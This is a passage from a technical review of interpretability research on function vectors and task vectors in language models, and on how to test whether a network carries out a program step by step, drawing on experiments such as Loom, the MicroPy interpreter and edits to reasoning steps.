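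"Function Vectors in Large Language Models" ranked all 448 attention heads in the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J on 18 tasks and kept ten. It used the same ten heads for every task, so function vectors differ only in what those heads output. It injected a vector by adding it to the activations at the last token, about a third of the way through the network, and let the later layers run as usual. The table shows average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and translation into French.

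| Model and prompt | Without the vector | With the vector |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, shuffled examples | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-J, question alone | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| Llama 2 (70B), shuffled examples | 52.3% | 96.5% |
| Llama 2 (70B), question alone | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These figures cover only questions that the model answers correctly after seeing ten proper examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores. Giving the model only the question is a stricter test than giving it shuffled examples, because shuffled examples still reveal the type of answer, such as capital cities. On 34 further tasks, with the vectors and only the question, GPT-J scored 46% and Llama 2 scored 74%.

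The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. The antonym vector raised GPT-J's accuracy from 0.3% to 67.7% on the prompt 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means'. The French vector made the model complete 'The word "daily" means' with "tous les jours".

Roee Hendel, Mor Geva and Amir Globerson independently reported a similar finding in 2023. Their task vector is the model's whole activation at the last token in a middle layer, and it replaces the corresponding activation in the new run instead of being added to it. Using the whole activation avoids having to choose attention heads, but it may transfer more than the task. Replacing the activation also erases whatever the model had computed at that position about the new input.

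### More than the type of answer

A vector might raise accuracy just by making a whole class of words more likely. If it promotes the names of capitals, a model given "France" may output "Paris" without any further instruction. When Todd and colleagues translated function vectors directly into words, several vectors favoured words of the right class. The vector for plurals, for instance, favoured "cards", "stocks" and "helmets".

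To test this explanation, they built artificial vectors that favour the same top 100 words as the real ones, to the same degree, but are otherwise unconstrained. When the model was given only the question, accuracy on antonyms was 48% with the real vector and 5% with the artificial one, and accuracy on French was 45% and 5%. The gap was smaller for capital cities, at 83% and 58%, so the type of answer may explain much of the effect on that task.

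Matching the vector's scores for all 50,000 tokens restored more of the effect, reaching 40% on antonyms and 42% on French. This is weak evidence for the vocabulary explanation, because 50,000 scores nearly determine a vector of about 4,000 numbers, so the artificial vector may have been a near copy of the real one.

The words that the model favours after an injection are more informative. When the question was "South Africa", the capital-city vector strongly promoted "Pret", the beginning of "Pretoria", and had much less effect on London or Paris. Tasks that share a vocabulary are another good check. Given "Sunday", GPT-J answered "Monday" with one vector injected and "Saturday" with another.

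Todd and colleagues also showed that a function vector v is not a fixed step from one word's representation to another's. If adding v turned "hot" into "cold" and "cold" into "hot", then adding it twice would change nothing, so v would have to be zero. The vectors also stop working when researchers inject them in roughly the last third of the network, so later layers apparently have to process the vector before an answer appears.

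### States that form just before the answer

*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (Li, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) shows that the states are more temporary than the name "task vector" suggests. The paper tests states from different points in a prompt that alternates "Q:" and "A:", using 14 simple tasks and three sizes of Gemma 3, an open model from Google. States from the colon just before the answer transferred most tasks, and they worked better when the prompt contained more examples. States from the letters "Q" and "A" or from the line break had almost no effect on most tasks.

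Yet a probe could identify the task almost perfectly from all these positions, including those whose states could not start it elsewhere.

Two tasks, counting the colours and counting the fruits in a list of three words, transferred poorly even from the best position. With 32 examples, the transplanted state still restored less than half the accuracy that the examples themselves gave. Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires the model to keep track of intermediate results, which one state at one position may not capture. Overwriting the activation may also have destroyed part of the count.

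When a prompt asked for a series of different operations, the state before the answer usually started only the first. States for the later operations formed at the comma before each corresponding answer, although inserting only those states did not fully restore the model's ability. This is some evidence that the model does not hold a complete list of steps in a single state.

### The same task in another format

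Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, compared function vectors for seven relations, such as antonyms and plurals. They took the vectors from open questions in two languages and from multiple-choice questions. Vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles when one came from open questions and the other from multiple choice. Vectors from the same type of question were very similar, with an average cosine of 0.90 in Llama 3.1 70B.

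They then injected antonym vectors into prompts that mixed antonym examples with French translation examples and ended with "salty". The vector from English open questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from French prompts instead promoted the beginnings of French words for "sweet", and the vector from multiple-choice prompts mainly promoted an opening bracket. These vectors therefore select something closer to "answer with a French antonym" than to "find the opposite".

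The researchers also built "concept vectors" from heads whose outputs stay similar when the format changes. In the same example, these vectors raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 points, whichever format they came from. But they usually had smaller effects than function vectors in a matching format, and they did little when the model saw the question alone.

Injected vectors can also fail when the answer depends on sentence structure. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (Yanaka and Yamamoto, 2026) used sentences such as "I do not call customer service often". With an injected vector, GPT-J found the negation word in about 90% of sentences and the newer Qwen3-4B in about 80%, but accuracy was between 0 and 50% when the models had to identify the words that the negation applies to. The models had answered all these questions correctly with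 ten examples, so the vectors lost something that the examples had supplied. Most versions of the second task also require longer answers, which may partly explain the low accuracy.

### Damaging the carrier and the machinery

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, removed the attention heads that contribute most to function vectors in 12 models. They chose the heads using 26 tasks and measured average accuracy on 19 others, with ten examples in each prompt. Accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads.

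They also removed induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. This seemed to matter too, but some of these heads also contribute to function vectors. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing only the other induction heads did about as little damage as removing random heads. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) confirms the larger effect of function-vector heads in three models, although the two that grew in depth during training or reuse their layers depend more on induction heads than an ordinary model does.

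These experiments complete half of the shared-machinery test. They show that removing the heads, which carry the signals that select an operation, affects many operations. To complete the other half, researchers would have to remove only the antonym signal from the heads' outputs and check that the model can still produce plurals and capitals. Removing whole heads can't show this because it removes the signals for those tasks too.

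*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) comes closer to testing this, using a task in which every sum is one too high, as in "1 + 1 = 3, 2 + 2 = 5". After 16 examples, Gemma-2 (9B) continued the pattern correctly 86% of the time. When the researchers replaced the outputs of six attention heads with those the heads produce on ordinary addition, the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing the outputs of six randomly chosen heads had little effect.

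The model can therefore lose the extra step and still add. The same six heads also mattered when the model had to add two to each sum, shift the letter of a multiple-choice answer, shift letters of the alphabet, or add in base 8. The model seems to use these heads to apply a shift in all of these tasks, and their outputs determine which shift it applies. However, the researchers replaced these outputs with ones from another task, so the experiment partly inserted "add nothing" rather than only damaging the model.

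Several heads, including a few weaker ones outside the six, each supply part of the shift. For an input x, one head promotes x + 1, another suppresses x, and another promotes all digits greater than x. Together they make x + 1 the most likely answer. Because the heads contribute in parallel to one step, they don't form a sequence of instructions.

Base 8 shows how limited this mechanism is. A base-10 sum needs correcting only when the last digits add up to 8 or more, and the correction depends on whether their total reaches 10. The model made the right correction only 16% and 14% of the time in these two cases.

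### An address or a set of steps

A successful transplant shows that a state is enough to start a task in a new context, but not where the steps of the task are encoded. A vector that makes a model produce antonyms could select a routine built into the weights, as a calculator key selects an operation. Todd and colleagues favour this reading. They compare function vectors to a program's references to its own functions and say that the vectors trigger a procedure without performing it. For antonyms, that procedure might even be a lookup table of opposites.

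If the vector is an address, it should work only where the model already has the routine. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested 12 tasks on six models and found that the vectors worked best on tasks the model already did well without examples (correlations of 0.72 to 0.87). The vector for naming a word's category, such as "fruit" for "apple", reached 90% in one model and 9% in another. But the prompts named the task, as in "The opposite of X is", so they cued the model to do it even without the vector. A task that was easy for any reason would therefore score well with or without the vector.

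Nadaf also found that the right city was almost never readable from the intermediate layers of Llama 3.1 8B, even when a vector made the model name capitals correctly. This could mean that the vector starts a process whose result appears only at the end. But the scoring may explain some of the gap, because Nadaf counted a steered answer as correct if it appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, but checked the intermediate layers only for its first token.

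Numerical tasks are a useful contrast because a model can't store a separate routine for every possible function. *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning* (Saglam, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used small transformers trained to infer functions such as f(x) = w·x from examples, with new random numbers w each time. A transplanted state would have to contain w. Function vectors failed on these tasks, as we would expect if they act as addresses, but the test prompts were also longer than any in training, which causes problems of its own. Even a vector containing w would not be a program, because w is data that a fixed routine uses, like the numbers in Stabler's adding circuit.

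*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a third possibility, that a task vector acts as one merged example, a weighted sum of the examples in the original prompt. The model would then work out the task from this example as it would from any other prompt.

In a simplified transformer, a single example gives the model a rank-one matrix, which sends every input to a multiple of the same vector. Such a matrix can map x to y and y to x only if y = x or y = −x. Dong and colleagues therefore predicted that task vectors would fail on most tasks that require mapping in both directions. With a task vector, Llama-7B scored 91% at changing lower-case letters to capitals and 99% at changing capitals to lower case. It scored 55% when it had to switch each letter to the opposite case, compared with 100% when the prompt contained ten examples.

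This failure shows a limit of task vectors, but the merged-example account isn't the only one that could explain it. A model with separate addresses for the two routines might also fail when one vector has to serve for both. Taken literally, the argument about W also rules out too much, because a rank-one matrix couldn't turn "a" into "A" and "b" into "B" either unless the representations of the two capitals lay along the same line.

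To tell whether a state points to a procedure stored elsewhere or encodes the steps itself, researchers need to change one step in the state and see whether only that step of the behaviour changes.

### Adding vectors

If function vectors encode parts of procedures, it might be possible to build new procedures by adding them. Todd and colleagues tried this with lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". They combined vectors for three tasks to get a vector for naming the capital of the last country:

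last-capital = last-copy + first-capital − first-copy

The subtraction should cancel "first" and "copy" and leave "last" and "capital". The table compares the accuracy of this sum with that of a vector taken directly from examples of the combined task, and with the model's accuracy when the prompt contains ten examples. Here the researchers counted all questions, including those the model gets wrong with examples.

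| Operation on the last item | GPT-J: examples / direct vector / sum | Llama 2 (70B): examples / direct vector / sum |
|---|---|---|
| Capitalise its first letter | 75% / 76% / 95% | 67% / 60% / 68% |
| Name the capital city | 32% / 15% / 60% | 81% / 91% / 94% |
| Put a verb in the past tense | 89% / 18% / 29% | 98% / 93% / 94% |
| Make a noun plural | 90% / 28% / 29% | 98% / 69% / 69% |
| Give the antonym | 25% / 2% / 7% | 67% / 43% / 47% |
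| Translate into French | 45% / 16% / 6% | 84% / 13% / 17% |

Choosing the last item and transforming it are therefore partly separable in these models. GPT-J's 60% is well above the roughly 20% that a model would score by picking one of the five countries at random and naming its capital. The sum failed at translation in both models, but so did the vector taken directly from examples. In Llama 2 (70B), the sum did about as well as the direct vector on every task, which suggests that the failures come mostly from the vectors and not from adding them. Llama 2 (13B) is an exception for capital cities, where the direct vector scored 73% and the sum 37%.

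Partial success of this kind fits both readings. The vector might contain two instructions, or it might be an address with two fields, one for the position in the list and one for the operation. I would expect such an address to behave just as these vectors do.

Adding vectors also doesn't record the order of the steps, because v<sub>A</sub> + v<sub>B</sub> equals v<sub>B</sub> + v<sub>A</sub>. The vectors for "double" and "add one" have the same sum in either order, but starting from 3, doubling first gives 7 and adding first gives 8. A model could carry out both sequences correctly only if something else supplied the order. The list tasks avoid this problem because taking the last country and then naming its capital gives the same result as naming all the capitals and then taking the last.

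### How a transplant can mislead

A vector might only make words of the right type more likely, without selecting a procedure. The best control is a second task with the same possible answers, such as naming the previous day instead of the next. A vector for one task should not produce correct answers to the other. Researchers should also report how often the model would be right if it picked words of the right type at random.

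A state transplanted from a single run may include that run's answer, particularly if it comes from a late layer. To avoid this, researchers can average the state over many prompts, as Todd and colleagues did, or record it on an unrelated question, as Li and colleagues did. None of the test questions should appear in the prompts that produced the state, and transplanting the same state should produce different answers to different questions.

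Training a vector to produce correct answers creates a similar risk, because the trained vector may start a task that the model's own state would not have started. Saglam and colleagues, for example, learned a weight for each attention head and got better results than with ordinary function vectors. According to *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026), accuracy is still the only established standard for comparing ways to extract these vectors. A more accurate vector may be more useful without being closer to what the model does by itself.

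**Researchers choose the layer on the test data.** Suppose a vector has no effect and the model scores 10% with or without it. Testing the vector at 32 layers and eight strengths on the same 50 questions gives 256 results. If these vary independently, the best will typically be about 24%. Results from neighbouring layers are usually similar, so the best score would be inflated less than this, but it can still make a useless vector look effective.

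Li and colleagues chose the layer on 50 questions and tested on the rest, which avoids inflating accuracy by tuning on the test questions. Todd and colleagues used roughly the same relative depth for all tasks in their main results, which leaves little room for tuning. Nadaf reports results for the best layer and strength, and Opiełka and colleagues for the best strength and number of heads, so these last two sets of accuracies are better treated as upper estimates.

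## Testing whether a network carries out a program step by step

A function vector can start a task even if it contains none of the steps. A network that interprets a program, with each step encoded separately, should pass two tests that a network fails if it only selects a stored routine. In the step-edit test, researchers change one encoded step and check that only the results that depend on it change. In the new-program test, they check that the network can run a program unlike any in its training data.

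### A three-line program

Suppose a program takes two numbers, x and y:

1. a = x + y
2. b = 2 × x
3. answer = a × b

The table shows the program's trace, the values it produces line by line, for x = 5 and y = 3. The other two columns show the trace after someone edits one line.

| Line | Original program | Line 1 changed to a = x − y | Line 2 changed to b = 3 × x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a) | 8 | 2 | 8 |
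| 2 (b) | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| 3 (answer) | 80 | 20 | 120 |

Each edit changes its own line and the answer, but not the other intermediate value. A network with a built-in routine for (x + y) × 2x would also answer 80, but no part of the state that switches on this routine stands for the plus sign in line 1. Changing that state could stop the routine or start another one, but it couldn't replace that one addition with a subtraction.

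A network could still pass by luck if it also had a routine for (x − y) × 2x. Testing it on long new programs makes this unlikely. With four possible operations per line, there are 64 ways to fill in three lines but about 10<sup>12</sup> ways to fill in twenty. New programs also reveal whether the network's state just has three slots, one for each operation. A network with such a state would pass every edit in the table but could not run a program with a fourth line or a loop.

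A network might pass both tests by reading the whole program at the start and turning it into a single formula. Stabler's third level rules this out by requiring each instruction to take effect at its own step. Researchers can test for this by changing line 3 to a + b after the network has computed a and b. A network that runs the program step by step should then output 18, but one that had already turned the program into a formula would still output 80.

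### An interpreter with hand-set weights

Networks that run interpreted programs certainly exist, because people have designed them. Turkcan (2026), in *Loom*, describes a transformer whose weights come from calculation instead of training. Its state is a grid of numbers with 155 rows and 1,024 columns. Of the columns, 928 hold instructions, 64 hold data and 32 serve as a scratchpad. The scratchpad includes a program counter, which records the position of the next instruction. One pass through the eight layers executes one instruction:

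1. Layer 1 compares the program counter with the position code of every column and copies the instruction from the one that matches.
2. Layers 2 and 3 identify which of 22 operations the instruction calls for and fetch the numbers it needs.
3. Layer 4 subtracts one number from another. All 22 operations use this subtraction, because the earlier layers prepare the numbers so that it gives the right result.
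4. Layer 5 writes the result to memory.
5. Layers 6 and 7 set the program counter to the next instruction, or to another one if the program jumps.
6. Layer 8 removes small numerical errors.

The grid then goes through the same layers repeatedly until the program counter reaches zero. A compiler translates programs written in a subset of C, including a Sudoku solver with 284 instructions and a playable game of Snake with 210. For a given grid size, the weights are the same for every program.

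The instruction columns store the program, and the eight layers execute it. Changing one instruction column changes one step, whereas damaging layer 4 should disrupt every program because all the operations share that layer.

A program can also be stored in the context. Turkcan contrasts Loom with an earlier transformer by Tzamos that interprets WebAssembly, a low-level language for web browsers. Tzamos's transformer takes the program as part of its input text and adds to a record of the execution at every step, whereas Loom overwrites a grid of fixed size.

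### A program stored in the weights

The weights can also contain a program that is separate from the machinery that runs it. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, designed such a network as part of a proof that relates the size of a network's weights to the length of the shortest program for the same function. The network is a looped transformer, which applies the same layers repeatedly.

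The store is a square block of weights, W, each of which is either zero or a fixed value δ. The pattern of zeros encodes the program. A small reader circuit goes through the block one entry at a time, using one pointer for the row and one for the column. In each pass, it computes

ReLU(Wc + δr − δ**1**)

and adds up the results. Here c and r are lists with a 1 at the current column or row and 0 everywhere else, and **1** is a list of ones. Suppose δ is 1, the current column of W is (1, 0, 1) and the row pointer is at 3. The calculation gives (1, 0, 1) + (0, 0, 1) − (1, 1, 1) = (0, −1, 1), which ReLU turns into (0, 0, 1). The total is 1, the entry in the third row.

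Each pass adds one position to the context, and the network writes the entry it has read there. After the last entry, a signal moves the executor from a waiting state to its starting state. The executor simulates a Turing machine, a simple computer that moves along a tape and reads and writes symbols according to a table of rules. It decodes the program from the context and runs it on the input. Networks for two programs of the same length differ only in the block W.

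This design shows how a step edit can fail even though a network runs an interpreted program. The code assigns a number to each possible pattern with a given count of non-zero weights, and that number gives the program. Moving one non-zero weight could therefore change many instructions at once. Researchers would find separate steps if they edited the decoded program on the tape, but not if they edited the weights one by one. A failed edit may just mean that they changed the wrong place.

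Musat's network exists only in a proof, which doesn't address whether training would produce anything like it. Like compiled transformers, it could still be used to test methods for finding stored programs, because the program it runs is already known.

### A transformer trained on random programs

Training can produce an interpreter too. In *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary transformer with 59.5 million parameters to run programs in MicroPy, their own small language. MicroPy has procedures, if-then choices, recursion (procedures that call themselves) and objects whose attributes a program can change. It has no built-in arithmetic, so a program that adds two numbers has to work through their binary digits. With enough memory, the language can express any computation.

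The network's input contains the definitions of all the procedures and the current state of the calculation. The network predicts only the next small step, which is either a retrieval or a rewrite. A retrieval looks up a definition or a value. A rewrite simplifies an expression, for example by replacing an if-then choice with the branch that applies. PENCIL, a fixed procedure outside the network, then applies the step, deletes working the calculation no longer needs, and gives the network the result as its next input.

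In one example, foo and bar are procedures that return their input unchanged. The network evaluates foo(bar(obj1)) roughly as follows:

1. Look up the outer expression, which applies foo to an inner expression.
2. Look up the inner expression, which applies bar to obj1.
3. Look up the definition of bar and record that its variable x stands for obj1.
4. Look up x and return obj1.
5. Do the same for foo.

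The training programs were random and mostly meaningless, and their traces had at most 128 lines. Because random programs rarely produce some situations, such as a particular stack of unfinished calls, a second generator chose a situation and then built a program that led to it.

Xu and colleagues tested the network on 252 programs they had written themselves, with traces of up to 7,552 lines. It predicted every token correctly across about 225,000 steps. This is a strong result on the new-program test, but the programs apply only six main procedures to inputs of different sizes: copying bits, flipping bits, adding, multiplying, checking a solution to a logic problem and finding one. The result also comes from one training run, and no single input was longer than the 4,096 tokens allowed in training.

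In this system, the definitions in the input are the store, and the trained weights together with PENCIL are the executor. The network had not seen the test programs, and its only information about each one is in the input, so it must work out the next step from the definitions there. This is good evidence that the system interprets a program. However, the researchers imposed the step-by-step format through the training data, so the result doesn't show that a network would start interpreting programs without such training.

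Xu and colleagues did not examine the network's activations, so nobody yet knows what happens inside it during a single step. The network might find definitions with one general lookup, or with many partial rules that each cover certain layouts.

The network's errors after less varied training are some evidence that it had learned partial rules. One test required copying a list of 52 attribute changes, longer than any such list in that training data. The network got the first 107 tokens right, wrote "obj182" instead of "obj47", and then finished the list correctly. Another test used a procedure with no inputs, which none of the training programs had included. The network got only seven tokens wrong in 3,544 steps, but these errors made the program fail. Both problems disappeared when the researchers added such cases to the training data.

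Researchers could test this further with an interchange intervention, replacing the activations for one definition with those for another and checking whether the network's next step follows the second definition. If the swap worked only for some layouts, that would be evidence that the network uses partial rules.

### Reciting a procedure and carrying it out

General language models learn from text that describes procedures and text that shows them in use. A model might do three things with a procedure that are easy to confuse. It might recite the procedure by stating the steps, such as "line up the decimal points and compare digit by digit". It might write the procedure out by producing the steps for a particular question, with intermediate values. Or it might be governed by the procedure, which means that changing a step would change what the model does next. Reciting a procedure or writing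 it out is not evidence that it governs the model, because a model could write convincing steps for an answer that it reached in some other way.

A model can put steps in the correct order without being able to perform them. *StepBench* (2026) includes a task in which models must order supplied steps. GPT-5.6-sol reproduced the reference order exactly for 86.8% of two-step procedures but only 33.1% of those with nine or more steps, though some of the other orders may have been equally valid.

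In 2025, Zhang argued in *Comprehension Without Competence* that language models systematically fail to carry out procedures they can explain. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 and gave the difference as 0.21. When asked how to compare decimals, it described the method correctly, used the same two numbers as an example, and concluded that 9.90 is larger.

Zhang gives three reasons for this. The first is that a model's representation of a number mixes all the contexts in which the number appears. LLaMA2-7B-chat continued "9.11 is a" with words such as "day" and "tragedy", but "9.9 is a" with "number" and "decimal". The second is that MLP layers cannot do exact symbolic calculations, so they store patterns instead. The third is that next-token training treats an explanation of multiplication and a worked multiplication as unconnected pieces of text.

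To support the third claim, Zhang took 250 arithmetic problems and wrote each as an instruction, an equation and a word problem with its answer. In LLaMA2-7B-chat, the representations of the instructions formed separate clusters, while the equations and word problems were closer together. This is weak evidence because instructions contain different words from equations, so a model that represented only wording would also separate them. Even if the model stores the two kinds of text separately, one could still influence the other, and testing for this requires an intervention.

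Zhang also describes these limits as unavoidable for models of this kind, which now seems too strong. The MicroPy network is a standard transformer that learned by predicting the next token, and the definitions in its input determine its steps. Loom's MLP layers subtract 8-bit whole numbers exactly. Zhang's argument concerns models trained on ordinary text, so these networks don't refute it directly, but they show that neither the transformer design nor next-token prediction is enough to prevent a network from following a procedure. The failures come from models available by 2025 that answered without tools or explicit reasoning aids, so they are weak evidence about later models.

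When a model can use tools, the tools may execute the program instead of the model. Xu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the source code of MicroPy and asked it to predict 996 steps. The model wrote its own Python version of the rules, ran it, and got 72.6% of the steps exactly right. The remaining errors came from differences between its version and the real rules. Because Python executed the steps, the score doesn't measure how well the model itself interprets programs, and researchers who want to measure that have to turn tools off.

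### Long procedures in the prompt

In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026), Panda, Kadasi and colleagues gave 15 open models complete arithmetic procedures of 5 to 95 steps, much like the three-line program above. Each step applies one operation to two earlier values. On average, the models' first answers were right 63% of the time for five-step procedures and 20% of the time for 95-step ones.

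If every step had the same independent chance of failing, a score of 63% for five steps would imply about 0.02% for 95 steps. The actual average is much higher, probably because it combines very different models and tasks. For example, models scored about 35 points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division, which can produce enormous numbers. The average curve therefore can't show whether any particular model was repeating the same step with a constant error rate.

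Some of the decline also has little to do with calculation. Outputs with no readable answer made up 29% of failures at five steps and 43% at 95 steps. Large numbers explain only part of the rest, since accuracy still fell from about 60% to 34% when all values stayed below 100.

Panda and colleagues also checked the written steps of the ten models that usually showed them. They judged each step using the model's own earlier values, so an early mistake didn't make every later step count as wrong. The share of steps before the first mistake fell from 89% to 28%. Most first mistakes were arithmetic slips, but using the wrong values or skipping a step became more common in longer procedures, rising from 22.5% to 36.3% of first mistakes. These mistakes are more relevant to interpretation than arithmetic slips are, because an interpreter has to find the right instruction and its values.

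For seven of these models, 12 to 20% of all answers were right even though a written step was wrong. This may have an ordinary explanation, since some procedures compute values that they never use again, and a model may correct a mistake without saying so. It is also possible that the written steps did not determine those answers. Panda and colleagues did not test commercial frontier models.

Lima, Slaviero and Haeusler (2026), in *An Experiment on the Simulation of Deterministic Turing Machines*, tested commercial models on 116 randomly generated machines. This is a good test of whether a model can run a new program, because it is unlikely to already have a routine for random rules. One of the paper's simpler examples has only three rules: replace 0 with 1 and move right, replace 1 with 0 and move right, and stop at a blank. Models had to work out one transition at a time and explain seven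 small steps for each. Each run ended at the first error. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, ahead of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but its accuracy was below 25% from 60 transitions onwards.

A network can fail on long runs even if it carries out each step reliably, because rare errors add up. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that, if errors are independent, raising the accuracy of each step from 99% to 99.9% increases the length that a model can complete half the time from about 69 steps to about 690. In their tests, they gave models the plan and the necessary knowledge, so that only execution could fail. Errors were not independent, because models made more mistakes when the context already contained some of their own. Larger models had the same problem, but letting models reason before answering reduced it.

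Performance can also decline with length on tasks that don't involve a procedure. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, asked models to satisfy several requirements in one piece of writing, such as avoiding a letter and using exactly three paragraphs. The requirements had no order, and failures on different ones were nearly independent. Even so, once there were seven requirements, GPT-5.5 met all of them less than half the time. To find out whether a model follows a program, researchers therefore need to see how its behaviour changes when the program changes.

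### Changing the rules of a language

A program's meaning depends on the rules of its language, which researchers can also change. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models programs in a simplified version of C, along with formal rules for running them. In one condition, the rules swapped the meanings of symbols, so that "+" meant subtraction. Under these rules, 2 + 2 should give 0, and a model that answers 4 is using the meaning it learned in training instead of the one in the prompt.

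In another condition, the researchers replaced familiar symbols with characters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which models have rarely seen. This removes the conflict with remembered meanings, so comparing the two conditions can help separate the effect of that conflict from general difficulty with unfamiliar rules.

The best models predicted the final values of variables correctly in up to 90% of cases under the normal rules. Accuracy fell by as much as 40 to 60 percentage points when the researchers changed the rules and used more complex programs. When models had to write out the full trace, the best score was 35%. A high score under the normal rules is therefore poor evidence that a model uses the rules in the prompt, because remembered rules give the same answers. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) uses similar changes in a task where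 models must predict whether a program stops with an error and, if so, which rule it broke.

### Editing a written step

When a model writes out its reasoning, researchers can edit the text directly. Suppose the model has written "a = 8" while working through the three-line program. They change this to "a = 9", delete everything after it, and let the model continue. If the later steps use the written value, the answer should be 90. If it is still 80, the model either did not rely on that value or corrected the error.

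*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) uses this method on questions a model has already answered correctly. It distinguishes three outcomes: the model ignores the changed step and still reaches the right answer, it corrects the step, or it carries the error through to a wrong answer. When the model carried the error through, its continuation was more likely to repeat words found only in the edited step, which suggests the edit caused the error. The model has to continue from the edited text, because it could solve the question again from the beginning if researchers instead showed it the full reasoning and asked for an answer in a new message.

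Almost any strange text might make a model answer wrongly, so a wrong answer alone is not enough to show that the model follows the steps. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) therefore uses interventions with a known target answer and checks whether the model's answer changes to that target. The method builds on activation patching, but researchers can apply the same check to edited text. Here the target is 90, and an answer of 73 would show only that the edit disrupted the computation.

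Editing a reasoning step can also give misleading results when the text already states the final answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) examines whether a model given finished reasoning mostly copies a closing statement such as "the answer is 80". If so, edits to earlier steps would have little effect, even if the model needed those steps when it first worked out the answer. Removing everything after the edited step avoids this problem.

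A step that a model writes may not affect its answer. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) makes small changes to the numbers in individual steps and calls a step "decorative" if it has little causal effect on the answer. But a model that corrects "a = 9" back to 8 may have reread line 1, in which case it was still following the procedure. Researchers should count corrections separately from steps that the model did not use.

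Changing "a = 8" to "a = 9" edits a value, not an instruction. If the answer becomes 90, the later steps depend on that intermediate value, which is evidence for an algorithm. But Stabler's adding circuit would pass the same test, since changing one of its numbers changes its result. So to get evidence for an interpreted program, researchers need to edit an instruction that the model has not yet reached. After the model writes "a = 8", they could change line 2 of the prompt from 2 × x to 3 × x and let it continue. If the model is following the program, it should then write "b = 15" and answer 120, without changing a.

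Some models reason in activations instead of words, so there is no text to edit. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) replaces the activations for one reasoning step and measures the effect on every later step, producing a table of how strongly each step influences later ones. Researchers could compare this table with a program supplied in the prompt. For the three-line program, changing a or b should change the answer, but changing a should not change b.
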